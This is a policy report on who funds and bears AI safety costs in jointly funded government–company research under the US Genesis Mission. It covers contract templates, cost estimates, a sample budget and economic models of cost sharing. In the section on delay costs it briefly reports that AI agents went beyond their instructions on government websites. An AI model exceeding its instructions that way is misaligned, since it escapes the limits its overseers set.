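# Who pays for safety when companies and governments jointly fund AI research

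## Joint funding of AI research and what counts as a safety cost

In joint funding of AI research, a government and one or more companies share the cost of building or studying AI systems. The government usually brings money, scientific data, supercomputers and the staff of public laboratories. Companies bring engineers, computing time and models they have already trained. Either side may also have to test the resulting model for dangerous abilities, attack it to find its faults, guard it against theft and accept liability for harm it causes. A contract can require all of this without specifying who pays for it.

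Nobody appears to have measured how much jointly funded AI projects spend on safety. The evidence comes from contract terms, economic models of shared research and older partnerships in other industries, and conclusions drawn from it are more often inferences than firm findings.

Suppose a company and one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories agree to build a biological design model that a malicious user could use to design pathogens. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains template contracts for such partnerships. One template, a data use agreement between the laboratory and the company, covers models that could enable this kind of harm. Under that template, "the Parties will conduct red-team testing and a safety assessment" before release or outside use. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause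 harm so that its makers can fix the faults.

The clause does not divide the work between the two parties or set a price for it. A separate funding agreement covers payment. In one version, the department pays the company in four installments: for signing the project agreements, curating the data, creating the model and closing out the project. No installment is specifically for red-teaming. The closest item is an optional bracketed passage under the third installment, on robustness against adversarial attacks. A third template, the Bridge Agreement, governs the collaboration itself under the heading "No Funds Exchanged." The company contributes in kind, and the department pays the laboratory directly.

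The partners can still pay for red-teaming by including it in the estimated cost of creating the model, and they can put a red-team plan in an optional attachment to the data use agreement. If they do neither, testing and scientific work have to share the same staff, and the testing comes just before release, when much of the budget is likely to have been spent.

The department offers a second Bridge Agreement for partners who intend to publish everything and so sign no data use agreement. They agree to release the finished model under an open-source license, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let whoever has them run it). This version has no red-teaming clause, although nobody can recall the weights once others have downloaded them. Partners who want red-teaming would have to write it into their statement of work.

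### The Genesis Mission

The templates belong to the Genesis Mission, a US program that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). The order directs the Department of Energy to develop standard agreements for cooperative research, data use and model sharing, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*.

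Companies were involved early. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (December 18, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to cooperate and ordinarily don't require anyone to spend money. In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to coordinate its partners. By July the consortium consisted of all 17 national laboratories, five plants and sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration (the department's nuclear weapons agency), and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations.

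The Department of Energy offered $293.76 million in federal project money through a call for applications, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). A small Phase I project receives $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, with a review after six months that decides whether the team may compete for more. A Phase II project receives roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department received more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026).

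On July 22, 2026, the department selected the first 278 projects. Host (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that companies led only 19 of them. The department and its laboratories led 87, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. But the winning teams included more companies than universities, laboratories or nonprofits, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. So the typical company in the program works under another organization's award. The lead institution must pass the relevant contract terms down to that company and answer to the department if the company does not comply.

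The program has since grown. On October 8, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, and a first-year total of 297 projects.

Private commitments are nominally larger than the first call. On the day of the first selections, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in partner support, consisting of computing credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. Host reported that Google's share was $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. In October, Wilkinson put the commitments of 11 partners at $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The July and October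 figures may overlap, so adding them could count some commitments twice.

### Contracts and contributions

The kind of agreement the partners sign partly determines what they can pay for. A grant gives a recipient federal money for a public purpose, and the recipient runs the project. A cooperative agreement also provides federal money for a public purpose, but the agency takes a substantial part in the work. Under a procurement contract, the government buys something for its own use.

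A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The *FFDG Prime Contract* is the agreement for running Fermilab, the Department of Energy's particle physics laboratory in Illinois. Its definition of a CRADA allows the laboratory to supply staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but not to give funds to non-federal parties. A company therefore cannot get cash from the laboratory for red-teaming under a CRADA, but it can ask the laboratory's staff to do the testing.

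Companies that win Genesis awards must negotiate an "other transaction agreement", a flexible federal funding contract that is not a grant, a cooperative agreement or a procurement contract. Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) explains that the Department of Energy can use these agreements to reach terms that the ordinary rules might not permit. The department and the company can negotiate a price for safety work.

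These agreements come in two versions. In the milestone version, the department pays a set sum once it accepts a deliverable, so a company gets nothing extra for testing more than the deliverable requires. In the reimbursement version, the company recovers its allowable costs up to the agreed federal share. These can include testing if the department accepts it as a reasonable cost of the project.

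A consortium is a membership body, and its members may use any of these contracts with one another. In the Genesis case, a company can have consortium membership or an award without the other. A red-teaming clause in an award agreement binds the parties to that agreement, but does not automatically apply to a company that has only pledged computing credits through the consortium.

Companies that take Genesis project money must also cover part of the project's cost from non-federal sources, which is called a cost share. For research, this is at least a fifth of the cost of the company's own part of the project. The company may pay in cash or make in-kind contributions of computing time, staff, data or model access. The Department of Energy requires contributors to value in-kind contributions using their usual accounting policies, and caps the value of donated equipment and other property at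 fair market value.

Computing credits and model access help with only some safety work. A red team can use credits to run a very large number of automated attacks against a model, but not to pay the biologist who judges whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen. An in-kind pledge worth hundreds of millions of dollars can therefore leave a project short of the few hundred thousand in cash that expert testing might take.

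### Six kinds of safety cost

In the rest of this report, "safety costs" means spending on evaluation, red-teaming, security and monitoring, plus the cost of delay and of harm that still occurs. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Security protects the model and its data from theft and tampering, and monitoring means watching how people use the model after release. Delay and harm are included, although nobody is invoiced for them, because a budget that omits them understates the cost of an untested model.

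For each of these costs, different parties can pay, do the work, decide how much work is enough, and benefit. The table shows who fills these four roles under the Genesis milestone agreement and data use agreement. In the first three rows, the "does the work" and "decides" entries are based on the contract text. Most of the "pays first" and "benefits" entries are inferences, because the templates don't set prices for safety work.

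| Safety cost | Pays first | Does the work | Decides | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The partner whose staff run the tests, unless the payment for the model covers them | Both partners | Both, by agreeing on the test suites | The partners and later users |
| Red-teaming | Open | Both, with no set division | Both, by judging whether the model could enable serious harm | Mainly people outside the project |
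| Security | Each partner, for its own systems | Each partner | Both; the laboratory for access to its computers | The model's owners, and the public where theft could lead to harm |
| Monitoring after release | Open | Whoever hosts the model, if anyone does | The host | Users and the public |
| Delay | The company | Nobody; staff and equipment wait | The partners, under the department's deadlines | People whom the delay spares from harm |
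| Harm that still occurs | The injured, until someone compensates them | Lawyers, insurers and repair crews | Courts, or the parties in a settlement | Whoever saved money by testing less |

The row for delay follows from the payment rules. Suppose a red team finds, a month before the deadline, that the model gives usable instructions for a dangerous synthesis. The company pays its engineers for an extra month while they retrain the model. The department pays nothing for the model until it has accepted the deliverable, and it may terminate the agreement if the company misses the deadline. The extra month benefits strangers who will never know about it. The company therefore has a financial reason to define the test narrowly or run it late, even if everyone on its staff means well. Reimbursement would reduce this incentive, because the department would share the cost of the extra month as long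 as federal funds remained.

The template covers monitoring in the least detail. It requires the parties to keep logs good enough for safety audits and to promptly tell each other about any security incident that affects the model. The data use agreement has no clause on monitoring how outsiders use a released model, and each party is responsible for its own later use of the model's outputs.

The roles can also be split across many organizations. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, a scientific model it is developing with the company Arcee and plans to release with open weights. It invited universities, companies and other laboratories to contribute tests, scoring rubrics and held-out evaluations (test questions kept out of the training data), and asked for scientists to review the model's behavior. The department chooses among the offers through a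 review process it controls. In return, contributors get early access for evaluation and credit in the technical report. A university that accepts those terms does part of the evaluation, and probably pays the salaries of the staff who do it, for a model that benefits anyone who downloads it. These contributions mostly concern scientific performance, so they are better evidence of how evaluation labor can move between budgets than of how the partners will fund tests for misuse.

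### Why the named payer may not bear the cost

Economists distinguish between who pays a tax and who bears its cost, and they call the final distribution of that cost the tax's incidence. A shop pays sales tax to the treasury but may recover most of it through higher prices. Similarly, a company or government that pays for safety work in a jointly funded AI project may pass some of the cost on to others.

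For example, suppose a company's part of a research project costs $500,000 and its required cost share is $100,000. The department lets it meet that share in kind, with $100,000 worth of staff time for red-teaming. The company is recorded as paying for the red-teaming, but it owed the $100,000 anyway and would otherwise have contributed engineering time or computing. The red-teaming therefore costs the company nothing extra and leaves the project with $100,000 less for research.

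Many federal contractors also recover part of the expense of their own independent research and development through the overhead rates they charge on government contracts. If such money counted toward a cost share, the government would be matching its own funds. When an applicant asked about this, the Department of Energy answered that teams may not use independent research and development funds for their cost share. The ban covers only the declared share, so a company that red-teams a model outside that share might still recover some of the cost from taxpayers through its other contracts.

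Companies may also expect to earn the money back. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, which was not part of the mission, told Host that companies invest and give up other opportunities first, and that "the revenue will flow" afterwards. If he is right, later customers, possibly including federal agencies, will pay for part of the safety work. But this is one person's view, and no figures on such revenue exist yet. Before any project had started, the law firm Carlton Fields told businesses in *Launching the Genesis Mission* to expect expensive data and cybersecurity obligations, and to negotiate over who carries the liability for AI use. A company that takes this advice will try to recover those costs elsewhere in the deal, for example through better ownership terms.

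Government agencies can also shift safety costs. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, a separate group of laboratory teams, includes one team for model evaluation and another for safety and security, according to the Department of Energy's March 2026 slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* These teams build software components for other projects to reuse. When a project uses these components, a public budget outside its contract covers some of its testing.

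Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If the reports are correct, scientists in unrelated programs are paying for part of the mission, including whatever safety work it does.

The cost of harm is the hardest to track. The department's other transaction template includes an indemnity, under which the company promises to cover the government's losses from most third-party suits that arise from the project. The indemnity applies only when someone sues, and a person who cannot trace an injury to the model has no claim to bring and bears the loss alone.

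## Listing and pricing the safety work

A cost share is a percentage of a project's estimated cost. If the estimate leaves out safety work, no cost share will cover it, and the partners will have to cut something else later to pay for it. They should therefore list and price the safety work before they negotiate the share.

The list should cover benchmark runs, expert red-teaming, outside evaluation, protection of data and model weights, logging, monitoring and incident response. It should also record when each cost falls due. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, distinguish periodic in-depth assessments, reviews after events such as a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring that runs all the time. A budget can follow a similar division:

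- **Once:** designing the tests and setting up secure storage.
- **At each release:** benchmark runs, red-teaming and outside evaluation.
- **As long as anyone uses the model:** security upkeep, logging, monitoring and incident response.

Some of the costs of releasing a model may soon arise more often. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behavior). A joint project that adopted this rule would pay for documentation for every such run, including runs that never lead to a release.

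### Benchmark runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Older benchmarks mostly collect a model's answers to a list of questions. Many newer ones test agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Each step adds to the cost of running the test.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports median costs of $0.44 to $2.47 per attempt at a task for four of the benchmark's top ten agents. The benchmark allows five attempts at each task, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), so a full evaluation at those medians would cost roughly $200 to $1,100.

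Some safety tests cost little. *PiSAs* (2026) describes a privacy benchmark for agents that serve several users at once. Its main set of tests cost about $1,550, or $0.24 per scenario on average. Testing a single agent cost $0.08 per scenario, while testing a group of agents under a central coordinator cost $0.41. A project that moves from one agent to several can therefore expect to pay more for testing.

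The total grows because developers test the same model many times. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over a common coding benchmark costs several hundred dollars, and a harder benchmark can cost more than $2,200. A development cycle can include dozens of passes. Thirty passes at $1,000 each would cost $30,000.

Reliable results cost even more because each test has to be run several times. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. The extra runs matter for safety because dangerous behavior can be rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one attempt out of ten, a single run misses it 90% of the time, while eight independent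 runs all miss it 43% of the time.

Developers can save money by testing models on fewer tasks. For tests made up of questions, researchers have cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5. But a safety team needs to find dangerous behavior, and the tasks it drops may be the ones that would have revealed it.

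The partners should also agree on a test setup before they ask for a price. One run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, has cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model, the software around it and how much text the agent may process.

### Work without a standard price

Prices are much harder to find for work that depends on people. Companies that give outside assessors confidential access usually do so under custom contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. A public testing institute's annual budget is a poor guide to the price of assessing one model, because it covers research and many models.

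Expert red-teaming has no standard price either, but the partners can estimate it from hours. Five biologists working for two weeks work 400 hours in total. At an assumed $200 an hour, including overhead, they cost $80,000 per release. The partners should replace that rate with a real quote and add time for writing up the results and retesting after fixes.

The cost of securing data and model weights depends heavily on what the partners already own. A laboratory with a guarded computing center may need only some extra staff time, whereas a small company may have to buy equipment, restrict its network and hire someone to run it. Every copy of the weights must be protected, so the partners can save money by keeping a single copy at the better-protected site.

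Logging means recording who used the model and what it did, and monitoring depends on those records. Incident response covers investigating a problem, cutting off access, repairing the model and warning users. Software can do much of the routine checking, but someone has to be on call to respond to its alerts. For a small project, that person's salary may be more than the cost of storing the records.

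### Costs that continue after the project

A Genesis project lasts nine months or three years, but scientists may use the model it builds for much longer. Once the award ends, the project has no money to pay the person who reads the logs, and the staff who know the model best move to other work. Under the milestone agreement, the last payment is for closing out the project. Reimbursement doesn't pay for later monitoring either, unless the parties extend the project to cover it.

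Thorough testing at release cannot replace that monitoring. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers change the model or its software and people start using it differently.

The partners can name a host that agrees to pay for monitoring from its own budget or from user fees. They can also set a date for withdrawing the model if nobody has taken over the cost. Neither option works well for a model with open weights, since the partners can't see what happens on other people's computers or take back the copies. Open release ends the expense of keeping the weights secret, but somebody still has to investigate reported faults and publish fixes, and no project money remains for that.

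### Whether testing is cheap compared with training

*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) argued that safety testing was too cheap to slow innovation. Wilson estimated that high-quality pre-release testing would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini model. Wilson called the calculation rough but argued that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

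The 2026 prices support this for benchmark runs on the largest models. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so spending $36,000 on repeated benchmark runs would add less than 0.1% to that cost.

The argument is much weaker for a small joint project, because a biologist's time costs the same whether the model cost $1 million or $100 million to train. Wilson's $235,000 would take up 31% to 47% of a Phase I Genesis award, but 1.6% to 3.9% of a typical Phase II award.

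For some scientific models, evaluation already costs more than training. The Well is a collection of physics simulations for testing such models. Training a model once can take 12 hours on a single high-end chip, which costs about $30 at the price Hugging Face assumes. Evaluating a new design on the whole collection requires 80 such training runs and costs about $2,400. The Well measures scientific accuracy, but some safety tests also involve training. For example, a red team may need to retrain an open-weight model repeatedly to see whether an outsider could restore a dangerous ability that its makers removed.

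### The cost of delay

Wilson's comparison also leaves out the cost of waiting, and two leading companies chose to wait in the fall of 2026. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. This was its second halt in three months, and the company expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

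On September 28, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at finishing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights; the delay did not follow an incident. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model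 pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Neither company appears to have published what its delay cost, but staff time alone could far exceed the price of testing. Assuming 100 employees who each cost $500,000 a year, six weeks of their work would cost about $5.8 million, roughly 25 times Wilson's estimate for a full set of tests.

Computing could cost far more than staff. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing put short-term computing at $5.0 billion for one quarter, or about $385 million a week. But a delay wouldn't necessarily waste this capacity. Anthropic buys it when demand exceeds its long-term supply, so computers waiting for a training run may be able to serve customers instead.

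Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues, but thinks this is a slight underestimate.

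Investors did not seem alarmed. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The essay also contained other plans, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

When a project stops, a large company can limit its losses by moving people and computers to other work. A joint project with a small team and fixed deadlines is less able to do this. If a $12 million, three-year project stops completely, it loses about $77,000 a week, or $460,000 over six weeks. In a nine-month Phase I project, six weeks is 15% of the schedule, and that delay could also leave the team unprepared for its six-month review. The department could reduce the disruption by moving the review or letting the team do other tasks first.

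### A budget for an illustrative project

Suppose a company and a national laboratory have $12 million and three years to build a biological design model. They release three versions, the first after one year. Researchers use the model through a hosted service from the first release until two years after the project ends.

Only the two benchmark rows below use published prices, and those prices are for general benchmarks because none exist yet for this model's own tests. The other amounts are assumptions for the partners to replace with quotes. The last column names the party that can probably do the work at the lowest cost, which may not be the party that pays for it.

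| Item | When | Calculation | During project | After project | Cheapest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and test design | Once | 300 expert hours at $200 | $60,000 | – | Laboratory |
| Secure storage for data and weights | Once | Equipment and setup | $250,000 | – | Laboratory, if it has a guarded computing center |
| Benchmark runs in development | Each release | 30 passes at $1,000 | $90,000 | – | Company |
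| Benchmark runs before release | Each release | Nine benchmarks, eight runs each, $36,000 | $108,000 | – | Company |
| Expert red-teaming | Each release | 400 hours at $200 | $240,000 | – | Laboratory for biology, company for automated attacks |
| Outside evaluation | Each release | $75,000 | $225,000 | – | Independent evaluator |
| Security upkeep | Continuing | $100,000 a year | $200,000 | $200,000 | Whoever stores the weights |
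| Logging and monitoring | Continuing | Half an engineer, $150,000 a year | $300,000 | $300,000 | Whoever hosts the model |
| Incident response | Continuing | $50,000 a year | $100,000 | $100,000 | Host, with laboratory experts on call |
| Reserve for delay | As needed | Six weeks at $77,000 | $460,000 | – | Company, if it can reassign its staff |
| **Total** | | | **$2,033,000** | **$600,000** | |

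The laboratory is the cheapest choice for the biological work if it already employs suitable specialists. The company probably has testing software and computing that it can use for less than the market price. Those advantages disappear if the laboratory's specialists are busy or the company has to rent computers, so the partners should each quote for the work before they assign it in the budget.

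On these assumptions, safety work takes 17% of the project's budget, or 13% if no delay occurs. Benchmark runs, the part with published prices, make up about a tenth of the safety total. The table leaves out harm that occurs despite the safety work, because no one can reliably estimate how likely such harm is for a model that doesn't exist yet. Work worth $600,000 remains after the project ends, and the partners must assign it to someone while they still have a budget to negotiate over.

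## Predicting how a cost share changes safety spending

Even when a budget includes safety work, the company decides how much to do unless the contract fixes the amount, so it may do too little. Its decision depends on what share of the cost it pays and what share of any harm it would have to pay for. A small model can use these two shares to predict its safety spending. Nobody has yet checked such predictions against actual spending in jointly funded AI projects. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment were lacking even for the AI market as a whole.

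### How much a company chooses to spend

The starting point is the standard economic model of accidents, which Shavell (2005) surveys in *Liability for Accidents*. In this model, spending more on care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. Anyone who pays for all of their own care and all of the harm wants to minimize that same sum, so they choose the best level without being told to.

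A company in a jointly funded project usually pays for only part of each. Suppose it spends *s* on safety, and an accident that does harm *H* happens with probability *p(s)*. The company bears a fraction *f* of the harm, through damages, repairs and lost customers. It pays a fraction *c* of each safety dollar, and the government pays the rest. The company therefore minimizes *cs + p(s)fH*. It keeps spending as long as another dollar of safety work saves it more than that dollar costs it, and it stops where

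−p′(s)fH = c

Here −p′(s) is the fall in the probability of an accident from one more dollar of safety work. The left side is the expected loss that this dollar saves the company, and the right side is what the company pays for it. Society bears all of the harm and all of the cost, so the best level for society is where

−p′(s)H = 1

If *c* equals *f*, dividing both sides of the company's equation by *f* gives society's equation, so the company chooses the right amount of safety work. A company that would bear a fifth of the harm should therefore pay a fifth of the safety costs.

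The partners can use this rule without knowing how large the harm would be or how quickly testing reduces the risk, which are both hard to know for a model that doesn't exist yet. But they still need to estimate *f*, which can be very small if only lawsuits make the company pay for harm. Shavell points out that a victim sues only if the harm is greater than the cost of suing. If an accident costs 100,000 people $2,000 each and a lawsuit costs $5,000, the total harm is $200 million, yet nobody has a reason to sue alone. The company would pay damages only if the victims could combine their claims, and even then it couldn't pay more than it owns.

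The *International AI Safety Report* suggests, however, that the prospect of losing users' trust could give companies stronger reasons to invest in safety than short-term competition implies. A company that sells many other products has more trust to lose than a startup with one model, so *f* can differ between two companies that sign the same contract.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that with no safety spending, a model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $200 million of harm. Each million dollars of safety work removes about 63% of the remaining chance, so the probability of an accident is *p(s)* = 10% × e^(−s), where *s* is safety spending in millions of dollars. The company bears 20% of the harm, or $40 million.

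Society's equation becomes 20e^(−s) = 1, so the best level of safety spending is $3.00 million. The company's equation becomes 4e^(−s) = *c*, so it spends ln(4/*c*) million dollars. The table shows the results for three values of *c*.

| Company's share of each safety dollar | Total safety spending | Company pays | Government pays | Chance of accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.39 million | $1.39 million | $0 | 2.5% | $5.0 million |
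| 50% | $2.08 million | $1.04 million | $1.04 million | 1.25% | $2.5 million |
| 20% | $3.00 million | $0.60 million | $2.40 million | 0.5% | $1.0 million |

When the company pays for everything, it stops spending on safety at $1.39 million. At that point, another dollar of safety work would prevent five dollars of expected harm, one to the company and four to other people.

Only part of the government's money goes into extra safety work. At a 50% share, the government pays $1.04 million, but total spending rises by only $0.69 million because the company pays less than it did before. Economists call it crowding out when public spending causes private spending on the same thing to fall. In this example, each public dollar replaces about 33 cents of the company's money. The subsidy is still worthwhile because the extra work reduces expected harm by $2.5 million.

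The minimum cost share for Genesis research is also 20%, but that is a coincidence. That share would lead the company to spend the best amount on safety only if it bore about 20% of the harm. If the company bore 5% of the harm and paid 20% of the safety costs, it would spend $1.61 million, a little more than half of the best level. If it bore 50% of the harm and paid the same share of the costs, it would spend $3.91 million, and the last $0.91 million would exceed the harm it prevented.

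### When a cost share does not change the decision

The company compares the cost and benefit of the next dollar, so *c* has to be its share of the *last* dollar spent. A capped award can leave that share at 100%. Suppose the government pays half of the safety costs, but only for the first $1 million of work. The company pays the full cost of any work beyond that, so it stops at $1.39 million of work, the same amount it would have done without the award. The government has spent $500,000 without increasing the amount of safety work.

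A higher cap would have some effect. If the government paid half of the first $1.5 million, the company would spend $1.5 million. A cap above $2.08 million wouldn't limit spending, because that is the amount the company would choose if the government shared the cost without limit. The fixed milestone payments in the Genesis agreements have the same weakness as a low cap.

Once the partners have agreed on a total project budget, the cost share doesn't affect how the company divides it between safety and research. It makes both kinds of work cheaper by the same proportion, so each dollar spent on safety still means one dollar less for research.

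The company's safety spending then depends on how much it expects to earn from research. If the last research dollar would bring it $1.50 in later revenue, the company stops testing once another dollar of testing would save it less than $1.50. In the example, it spends $0.98 million on safety, which is less than it would spend if it paid for everything itself but had no fixed budget. A project can therefore have a generous federal share and still include very little safety work. The partners can avoid this by giving safety a separate budget that the project team can't move into research.

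### Work that is hard to measure

Even a separate safety budget pays only for hours and computing time, and some hours of work are more useful than others. The quality of red-teaming is much harder to check than a benchmark score, because a report that lists no serious faults could mean that the model is safe or that the team didn't look very hard.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who has several tasks when only some are easy to measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Bonuses affect which tasks people work on as well as how hard they work, so the case for a bonus on one task is weaker when the person's other tasks are harder to measure.

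They proved an extreme version of this for a home contractor. The contractor divides attention between a task the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and one the homeowner can't, such as getting the details right. The job is worthless if the contractor neglects the second task completely. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put all their attention into speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. The proof assumes that the two tasks draw on the same limited supply of attention and that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus.

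The government might pay for a joint AI project's model to reach a certain score, while the engineers working toward that score are also supposed to attack the model. The more money depends on the score, the less time they will spend looking for faults. Paying for each attack would probably make things worse, since they could run thousands of easy ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks to different people, with strong incentives for whoever does the work that is easy to measure and weaker ones for whoever does the work that is hard to measure. In a joint project, the company could earn payments for the model's performance while a separate red team received a fixed fee for its time. The red team would then have no financial reason to rush, but the partners would be relying on its professional pride or its hope of being hired again to make it search thoroughly.

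### Free public testing

Instead of sharing the company's costs, the government can have a laboratory test the model for free. In the example, a company that pays its own safety costs wants $1.39 million worth of testing in total. If the laboratory provides $1 million worth of equally useful testing, the company can cut its own spending to $0.39 million and be just as safe as before, so the total doesn't change. If the laboratory provides $2 million worth, the company stops paying for testing and total testing rises by only $0.61 million.

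About $1 million of public money adds $0.69 million of safety work when it matches the company's spending, but adds none when it pays for testing the company would have done anyway.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of an AI supply chain. A provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, and both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training. When the provider does more safety training, the firms do less, but the total never falls. If the provider does enough, the firms stop completely.

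The same model can help a government decide whom to subsidize. Subsidizing the firms raises total safety spending as long as they are still paying for some of it. Once they have stopped, only a subsidy to the provider has any effect. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. It is therefore a better guide to routine testing of a customer service chatbot than to tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

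Crowding out also depends on whether public testing can substitute for the company's own. A software company with no biologists can't run a laboratory's tests for pathogen risks, so it has no spending on them to cut when the laboratory offers them. Public testing could increase private spending if it reveals faults that the company has to fix. A joint project gets more from free testing when the laboratory does what the company can't, and when the contract sets a minimum for the company's own work.

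Evidence on research in general doesn't settle how strong the effect is. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* surveyed 35 years of statistical studies and found the results "ambivalent". ITIF (2020), a US think tank that advocates public research funding, argues that government research leads businesses to spend more on their own, on average. Both sources cover research spending, and a company may react differently when the government offers to pay for tests that could delay its product.

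### When rival companies decide together

The model so far has only one company. A joint project may include several competing companies, and each may hesitate to pay for work that also helps its rivals. A benefit to parties who didn't pay for it is called a spillover.

d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, showed how spillovers affect spending on research. Two firms sell the same product at a price of *a − bQ*, where *Q* is their total output. Each firm's cost of making one unit starts at *A*. The firm's own research reduces that cost by *x*, and its rival's research reduces it by *β* times the rival's *x*. The spillover, *β*, lies between 0 and 1. Research costs γx²/2, so each further reduction is more expensive than the last.

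The firms first choose how much research to do, and then how much to produce. They always compete in the second stage. In one version of the model they also choose their research separately, and each firm does this much:

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

In the other version they choose research together to maximize their combined profit, and each firm does this much:

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

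The formulas differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β. The term 2 − β reflects how much a firm gains from its own research. The effect on its rival is 2β − 1, because the rival benefits from the spillover but also faces a stronger competitor. Firms that decide together count both effects, which add up to 1 + β.

When spillovers (*β*) exceed one half, research by one firm helps the other overall, so firms that decide together do more of it than firms that decide separately. Below one half, research by one firm hurts the other overall, and deciding together reduces it.

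For illustration, let *a* = 110, *A* = 50, *b* = 1 and *γ* = 2. The table shows how much each firm's own research lowers its unit cost, in dollars.

| Spillover | Each firm decides alone | The firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.8 | 10.5 | 18.8 |
| 1.0 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

With a spillover of 0.2, each firm's research is 60 × 1.8 / (9 − 1.8 × 1.2) = 15.8 if the firms decide alone. If they cooperate, it falls by 40%, to 60 × 1.2 / (9 − 1.2²) = 9.5. Both firms then earn more because they spend less trying to get ahead of each other, but customers get less output at a higher price. With a spillover of 0.8, cooperation raises research by 78%, from 10.5 to 18.8, and customers benefit too.

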